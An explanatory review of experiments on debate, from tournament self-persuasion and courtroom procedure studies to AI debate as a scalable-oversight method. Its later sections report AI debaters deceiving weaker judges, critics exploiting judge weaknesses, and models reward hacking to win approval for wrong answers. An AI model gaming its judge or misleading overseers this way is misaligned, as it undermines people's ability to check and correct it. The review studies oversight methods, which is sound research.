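At the start of the tournament, before debaters knew the topics or their sides, those who would later argue opposite sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the average debater rated a statement as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true if it helped their side than if it helped the other. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposition, the side supporting the motion, was to win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms, and the gap between the sides was about 6 points. This question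 excluded their own debate, so they weren't just expressing confidence in their own speaking.

Each of these shifts is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers found that the tournament effect was about a fifth of the usual size in laboratory studies, but they also averaged in a third measure that barely changed, which was how debaters divided a sum of money between a neutral charity and one connected to the topic. On the two belief measures alone, the effect was a little over a quarter of the laboratory average.

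After an hour of argument, the gap on facts was about 5 points. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only in the online tournaments, where the gap was about 8 points, up from about 7 beforehand. Neither change was statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a halving of the gap on facts, but it could easily have missed a smaller fall. On the second day of the online tournaments, about 80 percent of the gap on facts remained, even though the debaters had argued about other topics in between.

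The debaters did not simply ignore each other, since they could list about 25 percent more arguments for the other side after the debate than before it. The gap may have persisted because the debate didn't address the survey's questions. The rules forbid debaters to research the topic, so probably few of them knew the survey figure for free movement, and they were unlikely to learn it from an hour of debate, even if the arguments were good. The gap is therefore better evidence that debate fails to undo self-persuasion than that debaters resist proof.

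The debates did reduce disagreement along political lines. Before they spoke, debaters whose politics fitted the proposition rated facts in its favour about 5 points higher than others did. Afterwards, the gap was about 1 point. Many debaters had to argue against their own politics, which may have weakened their existing loyalties while creating new ones. Critics who say that debate hardens opinions therefore need to specify which opinions, because these debaters seem to have moved away from the views they arrived with and towards the side they were randomly assigned.

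Paying more for accuracy made no clear difference. In the online tournaments, the researchers randomly set the prize at €5 or €50. The gap on facts was about 8 points with either prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, but that could be chance, so only the result for facts is good evidence that self-persuasion persists when the stakes are higher. Even the €50 prize gave debaters only a modest incentive to avoid bias. The tournament judges, who answered the same questions without having a side, won the prize about 69 percent of the time and the debaters about 65 percent, so bias cost a debater about €2 on average.

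That comparison with the judges is also the best available measure of how much having a side reduces accuracy. The measured reduction is small, and the true effect may be even smaller, since judges tend to be experienced and may know more about public affairs.

More experienced debaters had a smaller gap on facts than less experienced ones (about 4 points compared with 10), but both groups were equally overconfident about their side's case. Tournament judges correctly predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, though they overestimated the effect on facts.

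One cause is that people look harder for arguments on their own side. Before the debate, debaters had found, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the shift in beliefs about facts and 44 percent of the shift in confidence. Debaters know that they have searched one-sidedly, but they don't fully correct for it. There is weak evidence that debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to fit their side also scored slightly higher, which would help explain why the habit persists.

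The experiment shows that being assigned a side distorts people's beliefs. It had no deliberation group, so it can't show whether the same people would have ended up with more accurate beliefs if they had spent the hour looking for an answer together.

### Why people may reason better in groups

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber think human reasoning is normally one-sided in this way. They proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. Speakers use it to find convincing arguments, and listeners use it to decide whether to be convinced. A speaker gains little from looking for objections to their own view, because listeners will supply them. On this theory, self-persuasion is a by-product of a one-sided search for arguments.

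This would explain why people reason badly alone, when nobody is there to object. It also predicts that they reason much better in groups, because people are more critical of others' arguments than of their own. The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side?

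Most people choose A, or A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7. Nothing on the back of the 4 can break the rule, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers. But a vowel on the back of the 7 would break it.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a puzzle of this kind to American undergraduates. Nine percent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. Copying a member who already had the answer can't explain the whole gap. If each student has a 9 percent chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group includes at least one who would is 38 percent for a group of five and 43 percent for a group of six. Many groups must therefore have found the answer by talking, perhaps because one member saw why the 4 was useless and another then thought of the 7.

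This is strong evidence that exchanging arguments can help people find the truth, but it is not evidence for debate, because the groups were looking for an answer together and their members were free to change their minds. If Moshman and Geil had told each student to defend their first choice to the end, as the persuaders in Tarragona had to, someone might still have explained the 7 perfectly, but the others would have had to keep disagreeing. A listener could have benefited from that exchange, but the students could not have changed their answers until it was over.

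The puzzle is also unusual because once somebody explains the answer, the others can check it themselves, without needing to trust the speaker or share their values. One person who is right can therefore convince four who are wrong. On many other questions, nobody can prove their answer to the others, so the group may just go with the majority or the most confident member.

The difference can be large even if people are equally good at both kinds of question. Suppose five people each have a 30 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right alone. The group will be right 83 percent of the time if one correct member can always convince the rest, but only 16 percent of the time if the majority decides, which is worse than one person alone.

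Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the audience as well as the question. The physics puzzles that Barnes and Christiano used at OpenAI had correct answers, but honest debaters who knew physics often couldn't convince judges who didn't. The four-card puzzle needs no special knowledge, so any adult can follow the proof in a few minutes. The choice between nuclear power and wind farms raises some questions with demonstrable answers and some without. A well-informed pupil could show the rest of the class how much carbon dioxide each produces, but not how much a ruined view matters compared with a small risk of a radioactive leak.

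## Experiments on judges who hear two human advocates

Most people who judge a debate can't check the answer themselves, unlike a student solving the four-card puzzle. A juror who wasn't in the tavern when a fight broke out has to rely on what the two sides report. In the early 1970s, psychologists and lawyers at the University of North Carolina began to test whether opposing lawyers inform such a judge better than neutral ones do.

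### Judges who expect guilt

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind published the first of these experiments in 1972, and the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska describes it in detail in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*. College students acted as judges and listened to 50 short facts about a man who had used force against someone who attacked him in a tavern. Half the facts suggested lawful self-defence, and half suggested that he had gone too far. Some judges heard a prosecutor read out the damaging facts and a defence lawyer read out the favourable ones. Others heard one person read out all 50. Beforehand, the researchers had led half the judges to expect guilt by reading them a series of cases in which such force was mostly unlawful.

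Judges who expected guilt convicted more often after hearing a single reader than after hearing two opponents. The gap was widest partway through, among judges who had heard only the damaging facts. Judges who did not expect guilt reached similar verdicts in both formats.

Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing a 1975 book in which Thibaut and Walker collected their experiments, suggest an explanation. Listeners expect a prosecutor to be one-sided and discount what he says, but they accept the same facts less critically from someone who seems neutral. If they are right, judges are protected by knowing that the speaker is partial, and a single advocate who openly argued for one side might make them just as cautious, but the experiment had no group that heard such an advocate alone.

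Damaska's main objection is that the case had no correct answer, so the judges who followed their expectation may have been right. The facts were evenly balanced, so if most similar acts were unlawful, guilt was more likely than innocence. Courts have good reasons to forbid that inference, but it doesn't count as a mistake in a study of accuracy.

Damaska also distinguishes the number of wrongful convictions from the total number of errors. Suppose 60 of 100 defendants are guilty and the evidence is useless. A judge who convicts everyone makes 40 errors, all of them wrongful convictions. A judge who tosses a coin makes about 50 errors, but only about 20 are wrongful convictions. Many people would prefer the second judge, even though that judge is less accurate.

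Both reviews criticize the experiment for misrepresenting European courts. Under inquisitorial procedure a judge questions the witnesses, but the judges in the experiment only listened in both formats. Diamond and Zeisel add that European lawyers also oppose each other and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. These problems are serious for anyone choosing between legal systems, but they matter less for debate, because a town council, for example, can choose between one neutral briefing and two opposed speakers.

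The side that judges heard last also influenced them more, although the facts were the same. A debate before a single judge therefore gives one speaker an advantage unrelated to the merits. Organisers can remove this advantage only on average, by drawing lots to decide who speaks last.

Thibaut and Walker also asked students in the United States, England, France and Germany which procedure they preferred. All four groups preferred the adversarial one, even though the French and German students lived under an inquisitorial system. But the students were judging fairness, and people can think a hearing was fair even when it reached the wrong answer.

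### How partisans search

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) studied lawyers rather than judges. It tested the claim, which economists later modeled formally, that two partisans find more evidence than neutral investigators. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students worked on a similar case, in which a man stabbed a friend who had knocked him down in a tavern fight. The students could buy facts in five rounds, with each additional fact costing more than the last, and then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

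Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict didn't affect their pay. The researchers also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought would favour that student's side.

Students acting as partisan lawyers bought more facts than neutral ones only when the evidence was against their side, about 26 compared with 20. The judge ended up with 18 to 20 different facts whether the lawyers were partisan or neutral, and the small differences could be due to chance.

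The procedures did change the balance of the facts that reached the judge. In this table, the first number in each pair is the approximate percentage of facts favouring side A:

| Facts available | Two neutral lawyers | Partisan for A, neutral opponent | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

A partisan lawyer facing a neutral one always skewed the evidence towards their own client. Two partisan lawyers gave an accurate picture when the evidence was evenly balanced, but otherwise they made the weaker case look stronger than it was.

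The tilt came from unequal effort, not selective presentation. When partisans faced each other, those with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 would have helped them. Those with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 would have helped. That gives a split of 35–65, almost exactly what the judge received. If both partisans had bought 20 facts and shown only the helpful ones, the weaker side would have shown 5 and the stronger 15, and the split would have stayed at 25–75.

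Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in the losing side's continued search, since the first evidence may be unrepresentative and more evidence can correct the picture. They admit that if the first evidence was representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger case. In their experiment it was representative, because the researchers fixed the percentages, so the neutral lawyers informed the judge better. Real investigators, however, don't know whether their first evidence is representative.

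The tilt also doesn't necessarily change the verdict. A judge who sides with whichever party has more facts in its favor would reach the same decision at 36–64 as at 25–75. The tilt matters more when the judge requires overwhelming proof or awards damages in proportion to the strength of the case. Lind and colleagues had no judge rule on the evidence, so they didn't measure accuracy.

The economist Gordon Tullock objected that nearly half the work in an American trial goes into misleading the court, since he supposed that each side provides 45 percent of the resources, according to Zywicki's *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. In the lopsided cases in North Carolina, the side with less support provided an even larger share, buying about 62 percent of the facts. But all of those facts were true, and the side with less evidence isn't always wrong. Zywicki makes the milder and more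 convincing objection that buying extra facts to make a losing case look slightly better wastes money if the case still loses.

Partisans were a little less selective when they had a partisan opponent. Lind and colleagues suspect that keen competitors misread some unhelpful facts as helpful and passed them on by mistake. Diamond and Zeisel think the partisans may have been disclosing bad news before the other side could, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. If the second explanation is right, facing an opponent can lead even someone who only wants to win to make something like a concession.

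Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers work hardest on their weakest cases. The students had one case each, whereas an overworked public defender has dozens and might settle the hopeless ones to spend time on those where it could make a difference. *Information gatekeepers* (2011) reports a laboratory game in which two adversaries paid to collect evidence, and players collected more when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high. This fits the worry in Kobayashi and Froeb's model that a rich party will collect more evidence than a poor one, and it would work against the underdog favoured in the North Carolina experiment.

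### Witnesses who adopt a lawyer's version

The North Carolina lawyers bought ready-made facts, but in practice many facts come from witnesses, whom lawyers often interview before the trial. Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested how such interviews affect testimony. In two studies, psychology students served as witnesses (52 in the first study and 51 in the second) and watched a film of a fight. Other students, playing either partisan or neutral lawyers, then interviewed them. A week after seeing the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

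When partisan lawyers interviewed people who had watched a film of a fight, these witnesses tended to shift their testimony in favour of the lawyer's client, even though they had no stake in the result. Judges who hadn't seen the film then heard the testimony, and the shift affected both what they believed had happened in the fight and whom they held responsible.

An opponent may struggle to correct this kind of error. Damaska had warned that witnesses may fill gaps in their memory with whatever suits the interviewer, and later mistake these additions for real memories. Cross-examination works best on witnesses who know they are hiding something, but these witnesses believe what they are saying. It can also make a reliable witness look unreliable, so the judge can't safely infer much from a witness who wavers.

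The results also depended on the lawyer's personality. Sheppard and Vidmar measured Machiavellianism, roughly a willingness to manipulate people, and found that partisan lawyers who scored low on it often got testimony that hurt their own client. This is close to a proper test of whether skill beats truth, because the film kept the facts constant while the lawyers varied. But the manipulation took place in a private interview, where no opponent could object. Sheppard and Vidmar also measured the trait instead of assigning it, so something else about these lawyers could explain the difference.

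Sheppard and Vidmar think trained lawyers would be more persuasive than students, so the real effect might be larger. They also note that courts may have safeguards that their simulation lacked. For example, if both sides interview a witness, they might push the witness in opposite directions.

Lawyers may mislead themselves as well as their witnesses. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how legal actors interpret evidence and what they believe about a case. Schwardmann and colleagues found the same self-persuasion in tournament debaters, and it could make a partisan interview one-sided even if the lawyer is trying to be fair.

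### When one side knows something

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a 2000 experiment. The researchers knew the hidden, decisive fact, so they could check whether each procedure revealed it. Which procedure did better depended on what each party knew. Zywicki reports that the adversarial procedure may be preferable when the information is "correlated", meaning that what one party knows gives some indication of what the other knows.

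An opponent is useful both because she wants to win and because she may have a clue about where to look. Suppose the seller of a used car knows it was once in a flood. A buyer who has noticed a damp smell will ask about water and keep asking if the answers are vague, while a neutral judge who hasn't smelled the car might never raise the subject. But if the buyer has noticed nothing, her questions will be no better than the judge's, and the seller has good reason not to mention the flood.

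Zywicki also says Lind and colleagues found evidence that adversarial lawyers are especially good at uncovering private information. Their experiment can't show this, because both sides bought their facts from the same supply.

When the fact stays hidden, the arbitrator in Shin's model draws conclusions from the silence and rules against the party who would probably have had proof. Block and Parker (2000) tested this in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* and found that people acting as judges didn't reason that way. Those in the adversarial procedure were more likely than those in the inquisitorial one to divide the money equally.

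That habit can cancel the advantage Shin found. In the earlier example of the leaking roof, neither party can prove anything in a quarter of all cases, and the builder is at fault in four fifths of those. An arbitrator who rules against him in those cases is wrong in 5 percent of all cases. An arbitrator who splits the money is half wrong in 25 percent, which is as bad as being completely wrong in 12.5 percent, the error rate of the arbitrator who investigated alone. So the economic case for hearing both parties depends partly on judges drawing better conclusions from a lack of proof than these judges did.

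### Answering a science denier

All the facts in the North Carolina experiments were true, but public debates often include false claims. Schmid and Betsch (2019) ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in total for *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*. The first used German university students, and later ones used more varied samples, including Americans. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. Everyone first heard or read an interview with a science denier, who argued, for example, that nobody should have a vaccine against an invented disease unless it is 100 percent safe.

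The researchers then assigned people at random to one of four continuations:

- Nobody replied.
- An advocate for science answered the content, for example by describing how laboratories test every batch of the vaccine.
- The advocate exposed the technique, in this case an "impossible expectation", since no medical product is 100 percent safe.
- The advocate did both.

Across all four groups, support for the behaviour that scientists recommend fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and people's intention to follow the advice fell by about a fifth of one. The fall was largest when nobody replied, and people who heard a reply were about half a standard deviation more favourable on both measures than those who heard none. Answering the content and exposing the technique each helped, but the researchers found no clear benefit from combining them. In the climate experiment, the denier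 lowered support for action but not people's intention to act.

Exposing deniers' techniques has the practical advantage that a speaker can prepare without knowing which claim will come up. Deniers use the same five techniques in many fields: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic.

Schmid and Betsch found no sign that arguing with deniers backfires with audiences who already distrust scientists, as some scientists worry it will. The denier had more influence on American conservatives and on people with little confidence in vaccines, but exposing the denier's technique also helped conservatives more than it helped liberals.

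The results are a good reason to turn up if the denier will speak anyway, but a much weaker reason to accept an invitation that makes the event possible, because every group heard the denier and on average people came away less favourable than they started. If a biologist refuses to debate a creationist, the creationist may speak unopposed, or the event may not happen. Suppose a denier lowers the share of the audience willing to be vaccinated by ten percentage points if nobody replies and by four if somebody does. Refusing is then better if the organisers are more than 60 percent likely to cancel. The case for refusing is stronger if a famous opponent would attract a larger audience.

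The format also favoured the advocate, who replied to a short interview and had the last word, which was an advantage in itself in the 1972 experiment. Scott's biologists, by contrast, had to answer an hour of claims, and their opponent could reply. Schmid and Betsch didn't test whether exposing a technique still works when the denier has used it 20 times and then accuses the scientist of dodging the question. The journalist Jesse Singal reports that they regard public debate as "only one building block" in the effort against misinformation, alongside teaching people to recognise it beforehand.

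### From the laboratory to open debate

The advocates could not answer each other in either of the North Carolina experiments. The readers in 1972 recited prepared facts, and the law students in 1973 worked in separate cubicles. The researchers therefore tested the effect of dividing the presentation, or the search for evidence, between two partisans. Defenders of debate expect most of its benefit to come from rebuttal, so these experiments could easily underestimate that benefit. They could also underestimate the harm, because nobody could lie, interrupt or charm the judge.

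The finding about unequal effort, like the economists' argument for paying partisans to search, applies mainly to formats that leave time for research. The finding that partisans make judges more wary may also apply to tournaments, where everyone knows the organisers assigned the sides. Such wariness seems less likely to help television viewers, who may take a confident speaker for a sincere one. Both findings come from experiments with student volunteers who heard nearly the same case about a tavern fight, so they need testing on other cases before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

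In 1975 Damaska proposed an experiment that would come closer to open debate. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list every fact a viewer could observe. People who had watched the film would then testify. Some judges would question them directly, while others would listen to two opposing lawyers examine and cross-examine them. The researchers could then compare each judge's findings with the film. They could also use lawyers of different ability to measure how often a skilled one gets a false version accepted. Some experiments on AI debate have a similar design, with a written text in place of the film.

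## Experiments with AI debaters

AI researchers have run much the same experiment as the one Damaska proposed, with short stories instead of a filmed crime. Julian Michael describes the usual design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Both debaters know a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read. The debaters argue for opposite answers to a question about the story and may use certified quotations from it. The judge then picks an answer, and would be right half the time by guessing.

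In most of these experiments, the debaters are AI models. The judge, a person or a weaker model, stands in for someone supervising a system that knows more than they do. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can measure the judge's accuracy. For comparison, some experiments have the judge answer unaided. Others use consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, and usually assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the way people already use AI, questioning one model and deciding whether to accept its answer.

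### Stories the judge can't read

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full text did no better with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues) added a round of counter-arguments in a second experiment, and judges still did no better.

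Longer exchanges worked when the debaters were people. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) found that judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between two people and 74 percent after a consultancy with one person. With AI models in the same roles, the figures were 78 percent for debate and 80 percent for consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 percent for people. The AI consultants were also bad at making wrong answers sound right, so consultancy was safer than it would be with consultants who were better at deceiving judges.

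Stronger models did better a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges reached up to 88 percent accuracy on questions about stories hidden from them. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This fits Aristotle's hope that truth gains when everyone studies rhetoric, but both sides improved, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the debater defending the wrong answer improves.

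When the judge can't see the story, a debater can also help simply by quoting the sentence that settles the question. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the researchers randomly chose which answer the consultant argued for. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from passing on evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

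### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose questions on which judges already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with the model GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

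| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the second difference could be chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. Its lead is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse. Nearly 23 percent of their consultancies ended with a judge abandoning a correct answer, compared with 9 percent of their debates.

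The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong, and the researchers set that rate. Judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the consultant argued for the correct answer and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With a consultant who was right 90 percent of the time, these judges would be right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after debate. If judges respond in the same way whatever the consultant's record, the two formats produce equal accuracy when the consultant is right about 70 percent of the time.

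So someone with a reliable AI adviser may do better by listening to it than by staging a debate. Debate is more useful when the adviser is often wrong or may be dishonest, which is the situation its inventors had in mind. Kenton and colleagues made the 2024 comparison fairer by adding a version in which models chose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often after debate than after consultancy.

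People have trouble resisting a single persuasive model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which AI models argued for true or false claims. When people were unsure of the answer, false claims persuaded them as well as true ones did. True claims had an advantage only when people were already confident in the truth. That advantage was smaller with AI persuaders than with human ones, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. An unsure person listening to one adviser is much like Gorgias's audience, and has more to gain from hearing an opponent who knows the subject.

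### People who start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate corrects people who start with a mistaken belief about a subject. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal in each group. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, read a debate about them, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. Each participant judged only one exchange, and the researchers analysed 507 human judgments.

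One debate was about what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater said that the country banned them and pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater said that the government had only funded research and then lost interest, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rules required every debater to stay consistent with one of the general statements, so the dishonest debater had to deny that Concorde worked. A reader who remembers Concorde can reject that claim without following the argument, and a subtler lie might have been more convincing.

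The best-known result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Nineteen of them moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among 80 people. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

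Accuracy did improve, but only to a modest level. Ninety-two people guessing by coin toss would do at least as well as these judges about 9 percent of the time. The debate group had also started ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Among people who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them still gave the wrong answer.

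The evidence for an improvement is stronger when the other groups are included. Two more groups read debates before discussing them, and the reading raised their accuracy by 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. Of these, 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

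Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their evidence for this is weak. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 percent before the debate to 58.4 percent after, which was not significantly different from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). They note that this group finished within a percentage point of those who answered the original question, but the comparison is too imprecise to support their claim, since the data are compatible with a difference of about 15 points either way.

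Deliberation after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. One of the two groups discussed the question in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes, and its accuracy went from 63.0 percent to 62.2 percent. In the other group, each person conferred with two AI models, and accuracy rose by about three points, which could be chance.

Voting had a larger effect. The researchers grouped judges of the same debate into threes after the fact and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debates and 62.5 percent after them. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3 percent. If three judges are each right 59 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority answer will be right about 63 percent of the time. The result of voting was therefore roughly what we would expect from independent judges, and voting helped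 only because debate had first brought the average judge above 50 percent.

### When the judge is a weaker model

People are too slow and expensive to judge the millions of exchanges that training an AI system can take, so weaker models would have to do much of the judging. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, the results varied from model to model:

| AI judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) |
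|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, are statistically significant. Most of these judges' training data probably already included the facts, so the debates could add little. That can explain why debate didn't help them, but not why Gemma fell to chance level. The dishonest side seems to have persuaded it to abandon correct answers.

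The researchers also gave AI judges a right or wrong initial belief and asked panels of them to confer after the debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, because judges in the minority tended to give way whether or not they were right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58 to 64 percent after conferring. This result supports the worry that identical models on a jury make the same mistakes, but the judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

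Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a rule that predicts when debate will help an AI judge. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. All three can see the problem. In their baseline, a consultant defends an answer it reached itself, so it doesn't have to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

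Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

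The second condition is easy to overlook. A critic meant to help the judge think can apparently lead it to do less checking of its own. In a sample of the judge's correct verdicts from one of the unsuccessful pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge had checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. The same researchers then added mathematics problems and, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

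Their most awkward finding for defenders of debate is that rebuttal rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings. Judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first objection. Using a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so extra text alone isn't enough. But the critic was free to agree, so its help was closer to a second opinion than to a contest.

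### Letting the models change their minds

Most AI experiments compare debate with a single adviser or with no advice, but the comparison that matters most to critics of debate is with deliberation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a form of deliberation on 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer to the end. In the deliberations, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

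| What the judge had to go on | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6 |
| A debate | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0 |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1 |

These are averages over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two judges. Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. On average, the judges also did worse after the debates than after reading the two cases separately, so the exchange of attacks seems to have hidden some of what the openings revealed. Felton and colleagues' pupils in Tarragona likewise did worse when they had to hold their position.

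The judge had almost nothing to do with the success of resolution, however. The two models ended up agreeing on at least 96 percent of the questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When both models settled on the wrong answer, nobody caught it. A judge who ignored the discussion and always took the first answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than with any of the formats. (A real judge might not know which model was better.)

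Resolution also relies on both models being honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They say a dishonest model would threaten debate to a similar degree. Supporters of AI debate would dispute that, since they want an opponent precisely because one system may be trying to deceive the judge. An experiment in which one model secretly works to get the wrong answer accepted would test the two methods more fairly.

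Debate did better with stronger judges. With one pair of models, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate after resolution than after debate, while the two stronger groups were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate after debate. This is consistent with the minimum level of judge ability that Elasky and colleagues found. If the pattern holds generally, debate as a method of oversight works worst for the judges who need the most help.

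### Training debaters to win

In most of these experiments, researchers instructed the models to argue but did not train them on the outcomes of the debates. The full proposal would reward the winner in training, which might teach models to make better arguments or to find better ways to mislead the judge. In an encouraging early result, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges became more accurate as debaters learned to win.

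Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied how debate training affects a model's answers, particularly through reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. When they trained a model on mathematics problems with only a weaker judge's approval as the reward, it improved at first, then learned to win approval for wrong answers. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

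The model peaked at 74.7 percent correct with a critic, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more. When the correct answers are unknown, nobody can tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy from declining is much safer to use.

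The experiments also support the case against debate. In early trials, when the critic's replies had no length limit, it soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The researchers think such exploitation is "probably the default result" of training with debate unless the rules restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. Barnes and colleagues had found the same problem with their physics puzzles, where exposing a trick took more text than the rules allowed.

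Kenton and colleagues report that other researchers who trained debaters on easier mathematics at about the same time saw accuracy rise while exploitation of the judge got worse. Nobody yet knows whether the more favourable result will carry over to questions without a checkable answer, such as whether a research plan is any good. A judge can confirm a correct calculation but may have no comparable check when two systems disagree about a value judgment.

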